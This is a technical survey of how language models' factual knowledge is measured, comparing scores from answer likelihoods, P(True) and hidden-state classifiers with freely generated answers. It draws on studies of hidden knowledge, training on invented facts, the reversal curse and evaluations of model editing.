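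When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number, it replied "2" or "3" in ten trials. Its tokeniser splits the word into "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and reliably reaches the right answer, 1. R1 is a different model, but a tester who scored its answers without letting it spell the word could well find the same weakness as in V3.

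In practice, a tester can sample some chains, score each candidate after every chain and average the probabilities. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.99 after nine chains in ten, and 0.05 after the tenth, which contains a mistake. The average is 0.90. A tester used to log-likelihoods might average the log-probabilities instead, but this would give the equivalent of 0.73, because the one bad chain lowers that average much more.

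Sampling reasoning chains before scoring the candidates brings back the randomness that likelihood probes otherwise avoid. If only one chain in 200 leads to a certain answer, a sample of 20 chains will miss it about 90% of the time. Most chains also contain a conclusion by the time the candidates are scored, so the candidate that matches it gets a probability near 1 and the others get almost nothing. Averaging these scores therefore gives nearly the same result as having the model answer many times and counting its answers.

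The theorem still applies to reasoning models if $\hat p$ is the probability averaged over all possible chains of reasoning, but nobody can add up all those chains to compute it. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that $\delta$ is small. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, reports that GPT-5 makes significantly fewer false statements than earlier models, especially when it reasons. A ranking made without the reasoning might not show any of that improvement.

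## Likelihood and generation compared on the same facts

In theory, a model can rank the true answer first but almost never write it. Several research teams have measured how often this happens in practice by testing models on the same facts in two ways, scoring candidate answers and having the models write their own. In this section, "factual" means consistent with the real world.

### Ranking a thousand of the model's own answers

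The most detailed comparison is *Inside-Out*, which measures how well a model knows a fact by counting pairs. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers (the same answer in different wordings) and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. Given a rule $S$ for scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\big]$$

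The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. If $K_q$ is 1, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, which the paper calls perfect knowledge. The measure resembles AUROC, but AUROC usually pools answers to many questions, while $K_q$ compares only answers to the same question.

The result depends on the scoring rule, so the researchers compared four. Three use the model's output probabilities: the answer's likelihood, its geometric mean per token, and P(True), normalised over the two verdicts. The fourth is a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the classifier would learn to tell answers apart rather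 than just recognise easy questions. Because it needs this training, the classifier isn't a likelihood probe.

The test had about 1,700 questions on who married a person, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess, and each question usually has one clear answer. Questions about capitals did not qualify because there are only about 200 possible answers. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model generated 1,000 randomly sampled answers and one greedy answer to every question. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it.

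Another language model judged which answers were correct. In a hand-checked sample, exact matching against the reference would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question.

The classifier scored higher than every output-based rule in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based rule (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based rule every time. Llama's gap is small because P(True) did well there; the classifier's lead over the two likelihood scores was considerably larger. A model can therefore have a good deal of knowledge that doesn't show in its answer likelihoods but that a tester can still detect by asking it to judge whether an answer is correct.

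### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus chassis from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores for six answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Mean per token | P(True) | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
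| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Likelihood ranks three of them correctly, because "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none. The mean per token gets one of these three wrong, because averaging helps the longer name "BMW Group" just enough to put it ahead of "Volvo", at 0.114 to 0.110. The figures imply that "Volvo" has two tokens and "BMW Group" three, since 0.110² is 0.012 and 0.114³ is about 0.001.

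P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" a very high score, but it gives "BMW Group" the same score, and the tie counts against P(True). The classifier ranks every pair correctly, although "Volvo" only narrowly beats "BMW Group". It scores all six answers below 0.5, including "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, so a tester who accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected them all. Its scores are useful here for comparing answers, but would have been misleading for judging a single answer.

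The example is weaker evidence of a stored fact than the perfect score suggests, because the question contains the word "Volvo". A classifier that favoured answers repeating part of the question would also have ranked both correct answers first. The researchers had removed questions that contain the whole reference answer, but this one does not contain its full answer, "Volvo Buses".

### Correct answers that never turned up

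Gemma's 1,000 samples included "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". For 56% of the questions, a model's samples contained no correct answer in any wording. For those questions, the list included a correct answer only because the researchers had added it.

Adding a missing answer never increased the share of questions that plain likelihood ranked perfectly, and it lowered the share in seven of the 12 combinations. One would expect this of answers too improbable to appear in 1,000 samples. The share fell because of questions like the one about the B58. If "Volvo" had ranked above every wrong answer, adding "Volvo Buses" at the bottom would have made a perfect ranking imperfect.

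The average $K$ for likelihood did rise, but mainly because of how the researchers defined $K$. In 97% of the cases where $K$ rose, there had been no correct answer before, so they had set it to zero. The added answer then only had to beat one wrong answer to raise $K$.

The classifier ranked the missing answer first for 7.2% of the questions on average, counting only those with no correct answer in 1,000 samples and a likelihood below 0.01 for the reference answer. The paper's introduction gives 9%, apparently under looser conditions. Chance explains little of this. The researchers' counts imply that each model gave more than 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the added answer first less than 0.5% of the time. The classifier also can't simply have been favouring probable answers, because these missing answers were among the least probable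 on the list.

A harder explanation to rule out is that the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the style of reference answers, which the added answers share. The correct answers in its training data all matched the reference wording, while the incorrect ones were randomly sampled and could take any form. A tester could check this explanation by adding false names in the same style, such as the manufacturers of other products, and counting how often they rank first.

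### From better rankings to better answers

If a scoring rule ranks answers well, a program can sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Inside-Out* tried this with the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| How the program chose the answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
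| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| The most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| The highest likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| The highest classifier score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| The same, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Any correct sample, if there was one | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing by likelihood gained only 1.1 points over greedy decoding, and choosing by the classifier gained 2.5. Choosing the most frequent answer did about as well as choosing the most likely one, which is unsurprising because an answer's frequency in the samples estimates its likelihood.

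Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained just one point in accuracy from the classifier, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. $K$ counts every pair, including pairs of answers far down the list, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer comes first, so a large gap in $K$ is a poor guide to how many more questions a model could get right. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the best output-based rule, so it doesn't show how much of the classifier's gain requires access to hidden states.

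*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that, on tests of grammar, comparing the probabilities of two matched sentences was generally more accurate than using a trained classifier with a fixed threshold to judge each sentence from hidden states. The better method varied with the grammatical rule. Part of the difference may arise because choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one.

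### Facts that return in their original context

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot produce. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had "encoded" a fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it finish the sentence. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a question. The model wrote eight answers to each version, without reasoning first, and another model graded them. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were right.

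The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model could write it when the surrounding text closely resembled what it probably saw in training. They used no likelihoods and did not examine the models' internals, so they could test commercial models such as GPT-5. A model may sometimes infer the answer from the surrounding text, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

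A fact counted as known only if the model passed four tests on it without seeing the article. Two tests used questions in the same direction as the text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two used the reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

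Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66%, even though the article's text made no difference to its chances. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect must be smaller, but it could still be substantial.

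Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to reach. The same arithmetic complicates this conclusion, because requiring a model to pass all four tests would also widen a modest difference in difficulty, while requiring it to pass one of two would hide it.

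The results with reasoning are better evidence. Models built for reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If the encoding test measured only chance variation, it probably wouldn't predict so well which facts reasoning could recover.

Calderon and colleagues also compared open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones. Multiple choice supplies candidate answers, as a likelihood probe does, but the model still wrote its choice. Reverse questions were harder in the open-ended format. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have stored the link in both directions.

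A simpler possibility is that a model given "Oasis" as an option starts from the band and recalls the club, which is the original direction. It could do this with P(True), where the proposed answer is part of the input, but not with a likelihood probe, where a left-to-right model has to predict "Oasis" from the club's name. This may be one reason P(True) did better than likelihood in *Inside-Out*.

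### Supplying only the first token

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) tested a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. The model's reply started with that token, and the model continued it by greedy decoding. The study covered 16 open-weight models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and three sets of English questions. The main results leave out one-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer.

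The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40% to 50% for all but the three weakest models. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come merely from starting the reply. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined.

A hint carries information, so somebody who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places, and swapped their hints, which were the first tokens of the answers. Each token was then the right hint for one question and the wrong hint for the other, which cancels out any effect of the token itself. They used only questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely choices. In the main analysis, the model's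 probabilities for the two tokens also had to be within a factor of 2.7 of each other.

If the right hint helped only by narrowing the options, the model should continue a wrong hint just as confidently. The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were as it completed the answer:

| Model | More confident after the right hint | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy when confidence chose between the two | Accuracy with the right hint |
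| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

All four preferences are modest but well above the 50% expected by chance, with between 1,485 and 2,845 questions per model. A model that identified the right start on a third of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score 67%, and one that identified it on a fifth would score 60%.

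Recognising the start may also require less than the full fact. The researchers matched the pairs on seven broad types of answer, such as person or date. If a question concerns a French physicist, a model that has learned only the nationality might complete a French name more easily than a Japanese one. The preference held for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers used narrower types, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

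The models rarely found the right start without help. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep its most confident answer, the gain was about the same as from an ordinary search for a probable answer. The model continued the right start more confidently than most other starts, but usually less confidently than the wrong start it had chosen itself. Comparing two matched candidates can therefore detect knowledge too weak to determine what the model writes.

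### Asking for a judgement

To find out which of two sentences a model favours, a tester can compare their probabilities or ask the model which is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches in four experiments. One used pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". In the direct version, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after the first four words. In the other version, they asked the model which word was more likely to come next and compared the probabilities of the same two words as answers.

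Both versions use probabilities without generating text, so random sampling cannot explain the differences between them. The second version is also harder because the model has to understand a question about a sentence as well as predict how the sentence continues.

Comparing probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case with three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The more a question's form differed from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that fails such a question may still have the knowledge. Their experiments mainly tested grammar and plausibility, not stored facts such as birthplaces, and they gave the models no solved examples.

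*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing knowledge of the world. It used pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", which contain the same words, so word frequency cannot explain the result. Across three datasets and six models with seven billion parameters each, log-likelihood was higher for the more plausible sentence 71% to 97% of the time. When asked directly, Falcon and MPT did no better than chance, but Mistral did better. On pairs like the one about the nanny, Mistral's instruction-tuned version scored 84% with the best question, compared with 73% for log-likelihood.

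The advantage of direct scoring may disappear in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters on grammar. Comparing probabilities was more accurate than asking the model below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate from 70 billion upwards. The two methods often disagreed about individual sentence pairs, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

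Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than those of another model. They found no sign of this once they controlled for how similar the two models were. An answer to a question about a sentence is therefore separate evidence, not a report of the score that a likelihood probe would have measured.

A later study, *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026), tested whether models infer from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent. Even with small models, asking usually worked better than directly comparing the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as continuations. The expected answer contains an extra word, which lowers its score if the tester simply adds up log-probabilities. The poor direct results may therefore reflect length more than the models' ability to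 draw the inference.

Competition between different wordings of the same answer is another source of disagreement on facts. A model should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" but will write the common term far more often. *RankAlign* (2025) measured consistency as the correlation between a model's scores for answers and its yes-or-no verdicts on them. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) that even a perfectly consistent model could do badly on that measure.

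They derive a correction by imagining an agent that never says anything it believes to be the wrong kind of answer. Let $p_V$ be the probability that the agent gives to an answer's being correct. Let $p_G$ be the probability that it writes the answer when asked for a correct one, and $p_{G'}$ the probability that it writes the answer when asked for an incorrect one. Then

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}=\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot r$$

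where $r$ is close to 1 if the agent uses common words more readily than rare ones to the same degree in both situations. Suppose a model is asked for a noble gas, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | When asked for a correct answer | When asked for an incorrect answer | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 20 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

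Plain likelihood ranks hydrogen, which is not a noble gas, above oganesson. The ratio ranks both noble gases far ahead and, with $r=1$, implies that each has a 95% chance of being correct. Real models are not such agents, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect the method to be weakest when it requests wrong answers, because developers seldom train models to give them.

### What scores reveal about a wrong answer

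Generated text doesn't show how close the model came to answering correctly. In FACTOR's human study, for example, models often wrote falsehoods about facts that they had ranked correctly. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for near misses by examining the probabilities at the first token of a wrong answer. In one case, the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral, and the model split a probability of 0.49 among three ways of starting it, "Saint", "St" and "C". The most probable token was "Mos", with 0.31, so greedy decoding chose it and got the answer wrong.

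Nine instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could start the correct answer in 16% to 47% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. The share rose with size within both model families. It does not measure how many errors were on facts the models knew, because about four-fifths of these replies began with a correct first token and then went wrong. For example, when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", the probability on "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. A tester would have to score both full names to find out.

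The remaining cases, in which the model chose a different first token, make up between 3% and 10% of all wrong answers and are more convincing near misses. But a first token such as "Saint" can begin many names, so some of its probability may belong to other answers. Scoring complete answers and adding up the probabilities of their different wordings would give a clearer result, if the tester knows which wordings to include.

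### What only generated text reveals

Tests of written answers can show whether a model would guess, decline or give a vague reply, but a likelihood probe can't. AA-Omniscience, for example, has a "not attempted" label for written answers. *Cortex* (2026) includes grading instructions for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with a similar label that also covers replies too vague to make a factual claim.

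Whether a written test reveals these differences depends on its design. *Inside-Out* told Llama and Mistral to reply "None" if they couldn't answer, but when a question asked about a spouse, its judge marked any reply that didn't name a person as wrong. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't distinguish an admission of ignorance from an invented name.

A correct written answer may also be a lucky guess, and one reply isn't enough to tell. Lucky guesses become common with 1,000 attempts, since an answer with a one-in-a-thousand probability has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Some of the 44.3% of questions for which *Inside-Out* found a correct sample are therefore weak evidence of knowledge. Calderon and colleagues' rule is much stricter, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing an answer would get at least five out of eight right in only about one in 2,300 sets of eight.

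Models make errors in longer replies that a test of isolated facts can't detect. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, wrote five factual questions on each of 600 topics. They put the questions to 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, first separately and then all five in a single request. Almost every model was more accurate when the questions were separate. In the combined replies, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

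Errors also came in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right 24% of the time, compared with 57% after four correct answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, with each error making the next more likely. The choice of topics could produce similar runs, because half came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. A model that has learned little about an obscure subject will get several facts wrong even if one error does not cause another.

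A likelihood probe could help separate these explanations. The tester would score candidate answers for the fifth fact after the model's own four statements, and again after a corrected version of them. If the true answer ranked higher after the corrections, the earlier mistakes would be at least partly responsible. But the tester would first have to let the model generate text to get those mistakes.

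## Experiments that control what the model was taught

Outsiders seldom know how often a particular fact appeared in a language model's training data, or how it was worded. Software such as LM-PUB-QUIZ can retest a model as its training proceeds, but the scores don't show which text changed them. Some researchers therefore invent or alter a fact, teach it to a model, and compare the probability of the answer before and after. If nothing else differs, the teaching caused the change. In these experiments, an answer is "factual" if it agrees with what the researchers taught, which is usually untrue of the real world.

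### Invented facts in the training text

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 passages about imaginary things, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon. They then took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with published training data, and resumed training with these passages mixed in. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in the same wording, and 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Repeat appearances were 100 training steps apart, and each step updates the model's weights after about four million tokens of text.

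Every passage came with 15 unfinished sentences. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five required combining several of its statements. At each step, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the missing ending, such as "Zorgon's leadership".

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell, but not all the way back, so the gains from repeated exposures added up. Chang and colleagues measured the gain from an exposure as the rise from just before it to the highest point in the next 50 steps. The gain was largest for repeated sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. It was larger with seven billion parameters than with one billion, but no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of earlier training than after 170 billion.

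To measure forgetting, let $\ell_0$ be the log-probability before any exposure and $\ell(t)$ the log-probability $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. The share of the gain that remains is

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_0}{\ell(0)-\ell_0}$$

This share fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_1)-R(t_2)\approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

With $a=0.25$, the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time $t$ grows tenfold, so half of it disappears between step 10 and step 1,000. These are the results for the larger model after 500 billion tokens of earlier training:

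| What the test sentence requires | $a$, same wording | $a$, paraphrases | Tokens until the gain is gone, same wording | Tokens until the gain is gone, paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating a sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 105 billion | 234 billion |
| Completing a paraphrase of it | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 billion | 87 billion |
| Combining statements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 209 billion | 759 billion |

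The token counts are extrapolations. Chang and colleagues followed the models for about 1,500 steps after the insertions ended, or roughly six billion tokens, and even the shortest estimate is 14 times as long as that. They suggest that a model can never learn a fact that appears too rarely, because each gain fades before the next exposure. This would explain why models do badly on obscure facts, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

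Another reason for caution is that the passage about Mars repeats "Zorgon-Calidus government" in sentence after sentence, and some test sentences end with this phrase. Its log-probability could rise because the name has become familiar, whether or not the model has learned what the government did. Scoring a false ending from the same passage would distinguish learning the fact from familiarity with the name.

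### Before the model can state the fact

Changes in likelihood can show that a model is learning long before its written answers change. Suppose one passage raises an answer's log-probability from −12 to −10. The answer is now seven times as probable, but its probability is still only about 1 in 22,000, so someone reading the model's replies would notice no change. Chang and colleagues think these gains accumulate until the fact appears in the output, but this is a hypothesis because they did not test written answers.

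In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch and taught it four of Chang and colleagues' passages, using thousands of paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers to 16 questions about the passages. The program inserted more paraphrases if the average was below a steadily rising target and fewer if it was above. At the end of training, the average probability was 0.05 and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly.

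The two numbers are compatible if the probability was unevenly spread across the answers. Four answers at 0.2 and twelve near zero would average 0.05, and the model could well write those four but not the other twelve. The average doesn't show this difference, which is a reason to report the answers separately.

Models can sometimes guess invented facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about made-up documents, and larger models beat chance before any training on those documents. The score before training therefore matters, as does a control model trained on the same ordinary text without the made-up material. In *FictionalQA*, the control's score stayed flat, which supports attributing the other models' gains to the documents.

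### Asking for a fact in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used false candidates to test whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 30 facts about imaginary celebrities. One fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name before the description. GPT-4 had invented the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that this keeps the facts from matching or contradicting anything in the models' earlier training.

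The largest model produced the exact description 50% of the time when given a name, but never produced the name when given a description. Recall also worked in only one direction for a second group of facts, in which the description came first. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time, but the right description only 0.1% of the time.

Berglund and colleagues also compared log-probabilities for the first group. They gave the models each description in ten new prompts and scored the correct name and a random name from the training set. These are averages over three training runs for each size of model:

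| Parameters | Correct name | Random name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.6 | −10.0 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.4 | −9.6 |
| 175 billion | −13.6 | −13.4 |

None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference, and the correct name scored slightly lower in 11 of them. This may be because some random names came from the second group, where the model had learned to write names after descriptions. If so, the comparison was slightly biased against the correct name and could have hidden a small gain.

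The log-probabilities are stronger evidence than a wrong written answer because they would have shown a large gain even if the model still wrote the wrong name. A log-probability of −10.5 corresponds to about 1 in 36,000. If the training had made the correct name a hundred times as probable, at 1 in 360, the model would almost certainly have kept writing something else, but the log-probability would have risen by 4.6. Judging by the reported p-values, a single run could detect a difference of about 1, so the experiment can't rule out that the correct name became perhaps two or three times as probable, but it does rule out a hundredfold increase.

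The same kind of model can reverse "A is B" when the sentence is in its prompt, so the failure concerns what the model retains from training rather than its ability to reason. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers an explanation by proving that, in a simplified model, training only on facts in one direction leaves the correct reverse answer exactly tied with every wrong one. This is close to what Berglund and colleagues measured.

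### When the effect disappears

The effect depends on which words the model has to predict during training. Training an ordinary left-to-right model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of ..." teaches it to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which instead learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80% of reversed facts right, while Llama got none right.

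Changing the training text can also help left-to-right models. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. These models did far better on reversed facts. Masked diffusion models, which can fill in hidden tokens in any order, also have less trouble with reversed facts, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) analyses why. The paper also notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid test. "A robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin, so a model should reject the reversed version.

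A model that answers correctly in both directions may have stored the fact twice, once for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training methods that let models answer in both directions. Each worked only if the training made the model predict the name that the reverse question asks for, and the models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one shared fact. A likelihood probe therefore tests a fact only in the direction asked. Direction seems to matter in large commercial models too. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about real celebrities, it named a parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

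### Scoring edited facts

Model editing changes a fact by altering a small part of a trained model's weights, for example so that Tim Cook works for Amazon instead of Apple. The usual scores come from likelihoods. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) counts an edit as a success if

$$P(\text{new answer}\mid\text{prompt})>P(\text{old answer}\mid\text{prompt})$$

and *Moir* (2026) still includes a version of this score, using the average probability per token. The comparison is easy to pass. If "Amazon" has a probability of 0.03 after the edit, "Apple" has 0.02 and "Microsoft" has 0.20, the edit succeeds on paper, although the model is more likely to write "Microsoft" than either.

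A second common score uses teacher forcing. For each token of the new answer, the tester supplies the correct tokens before it and checks whether the model's top prediction is correct. Suppose the new answer is "Horacio Coppola" and each name is one token. A model that would start with the wrong first name still gets half the credit if it predicts "Coppola" once the tester supplies "Horacio". *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as one reason edits can pass such a test but fail when the model writes freely, since a wrong first token then affects everything after it.

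The two scores differ, but for one-token answers the first is at least as lenient as the second, because a token that ranks above every other token must also rank above the old answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared teacher forcing with free generation. They applied six editing methods to three models with seven or eight billion parameters, changing one fact at a time. In the second test, the model received a question with instructions and wrote until it stopped by itself, and another model judged the reply. The averages were:

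| Set of edits | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

The drop varied widely between methods. On CounterFact with Llama 3, MEMIT fell from 99.8% to 88.2%, and GRACE fell from 100% to 0.8%. Teacher forcing therefore exaggerated the success of both methods and ranked GRACE, the worse one, first.

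Yang and colleagues also changed the test one step at a time. For MEMIT with Llama 3 on QAEdit, using questions without instructions, the initial score was 96.5%. Letting the model write its own tokens lowered it to 92.9%, and replacing token matching with a judge lowered it to 88.6%. Both tests cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer, and letting the model continue until it stopped naturally lowered the score to 46.1%. Most of the loss came from what the model wrote after its answer, as in a reply stating that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

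The 88.6% figure better indicates whether the edit made the new answer the model's top choice, while the 46.1% figure better indicates whether a user would get a good reply. Comparing the new and old answers measures neither, because it ignores all other answers and any text that follows.

### What free generation finds in edited models

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, made 1,000 edits to a model and let it write up to 50 tokens for each. An edit passed if the reply contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one. With Llama 3, 90.9% of the CounterFact edits made with MEMIT passed. This fell to 72.7% when a sentence related to the old answer came first, such as one about the iPhone before a question about Tim Cook, and to 46.4% when the sentence contained the old answer. On zsRE, only 48.7% of MEMIT's edits passed even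 without such a sentence. With two other methods, MEND and IKE, 0% to 1% passed.

The rule is sometimes too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the edit changed an actor's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The model wrote that it was Dutch and that he also understood French well. The rule counts this as a failure, although both statements can be true. A better example of an old fact returning is a model that wrote that Melilla was in Europe and then placed it in Africa. The 90.9% figure may therefore understate how often the new answer was in place, while the probability comparison can overstate it.

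The new answer's probability is more informative than whether it exceeds the old answer's probability. MEMIT's average probability for the new answer fell from 71% to 64% when the distracting sentence came from a user in a chat instead of preceding the prompt as plain text. The success rate, measured on replies of up to ten tokens, fell from 87% to 74%.

Even when an edited model writes the correct answer, the edit may have made only a narrow change. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods on four datasets. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The researchers took this as evidence that editing ties a name to a word without regard to meaning. But unedited models often ignore "not" too, so the failure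 is evidence against editing only to the extent that it is more common for edited facts than for facts learned normally. The methods also did much worse when the researchers asked the models whether the new fact was true or false.

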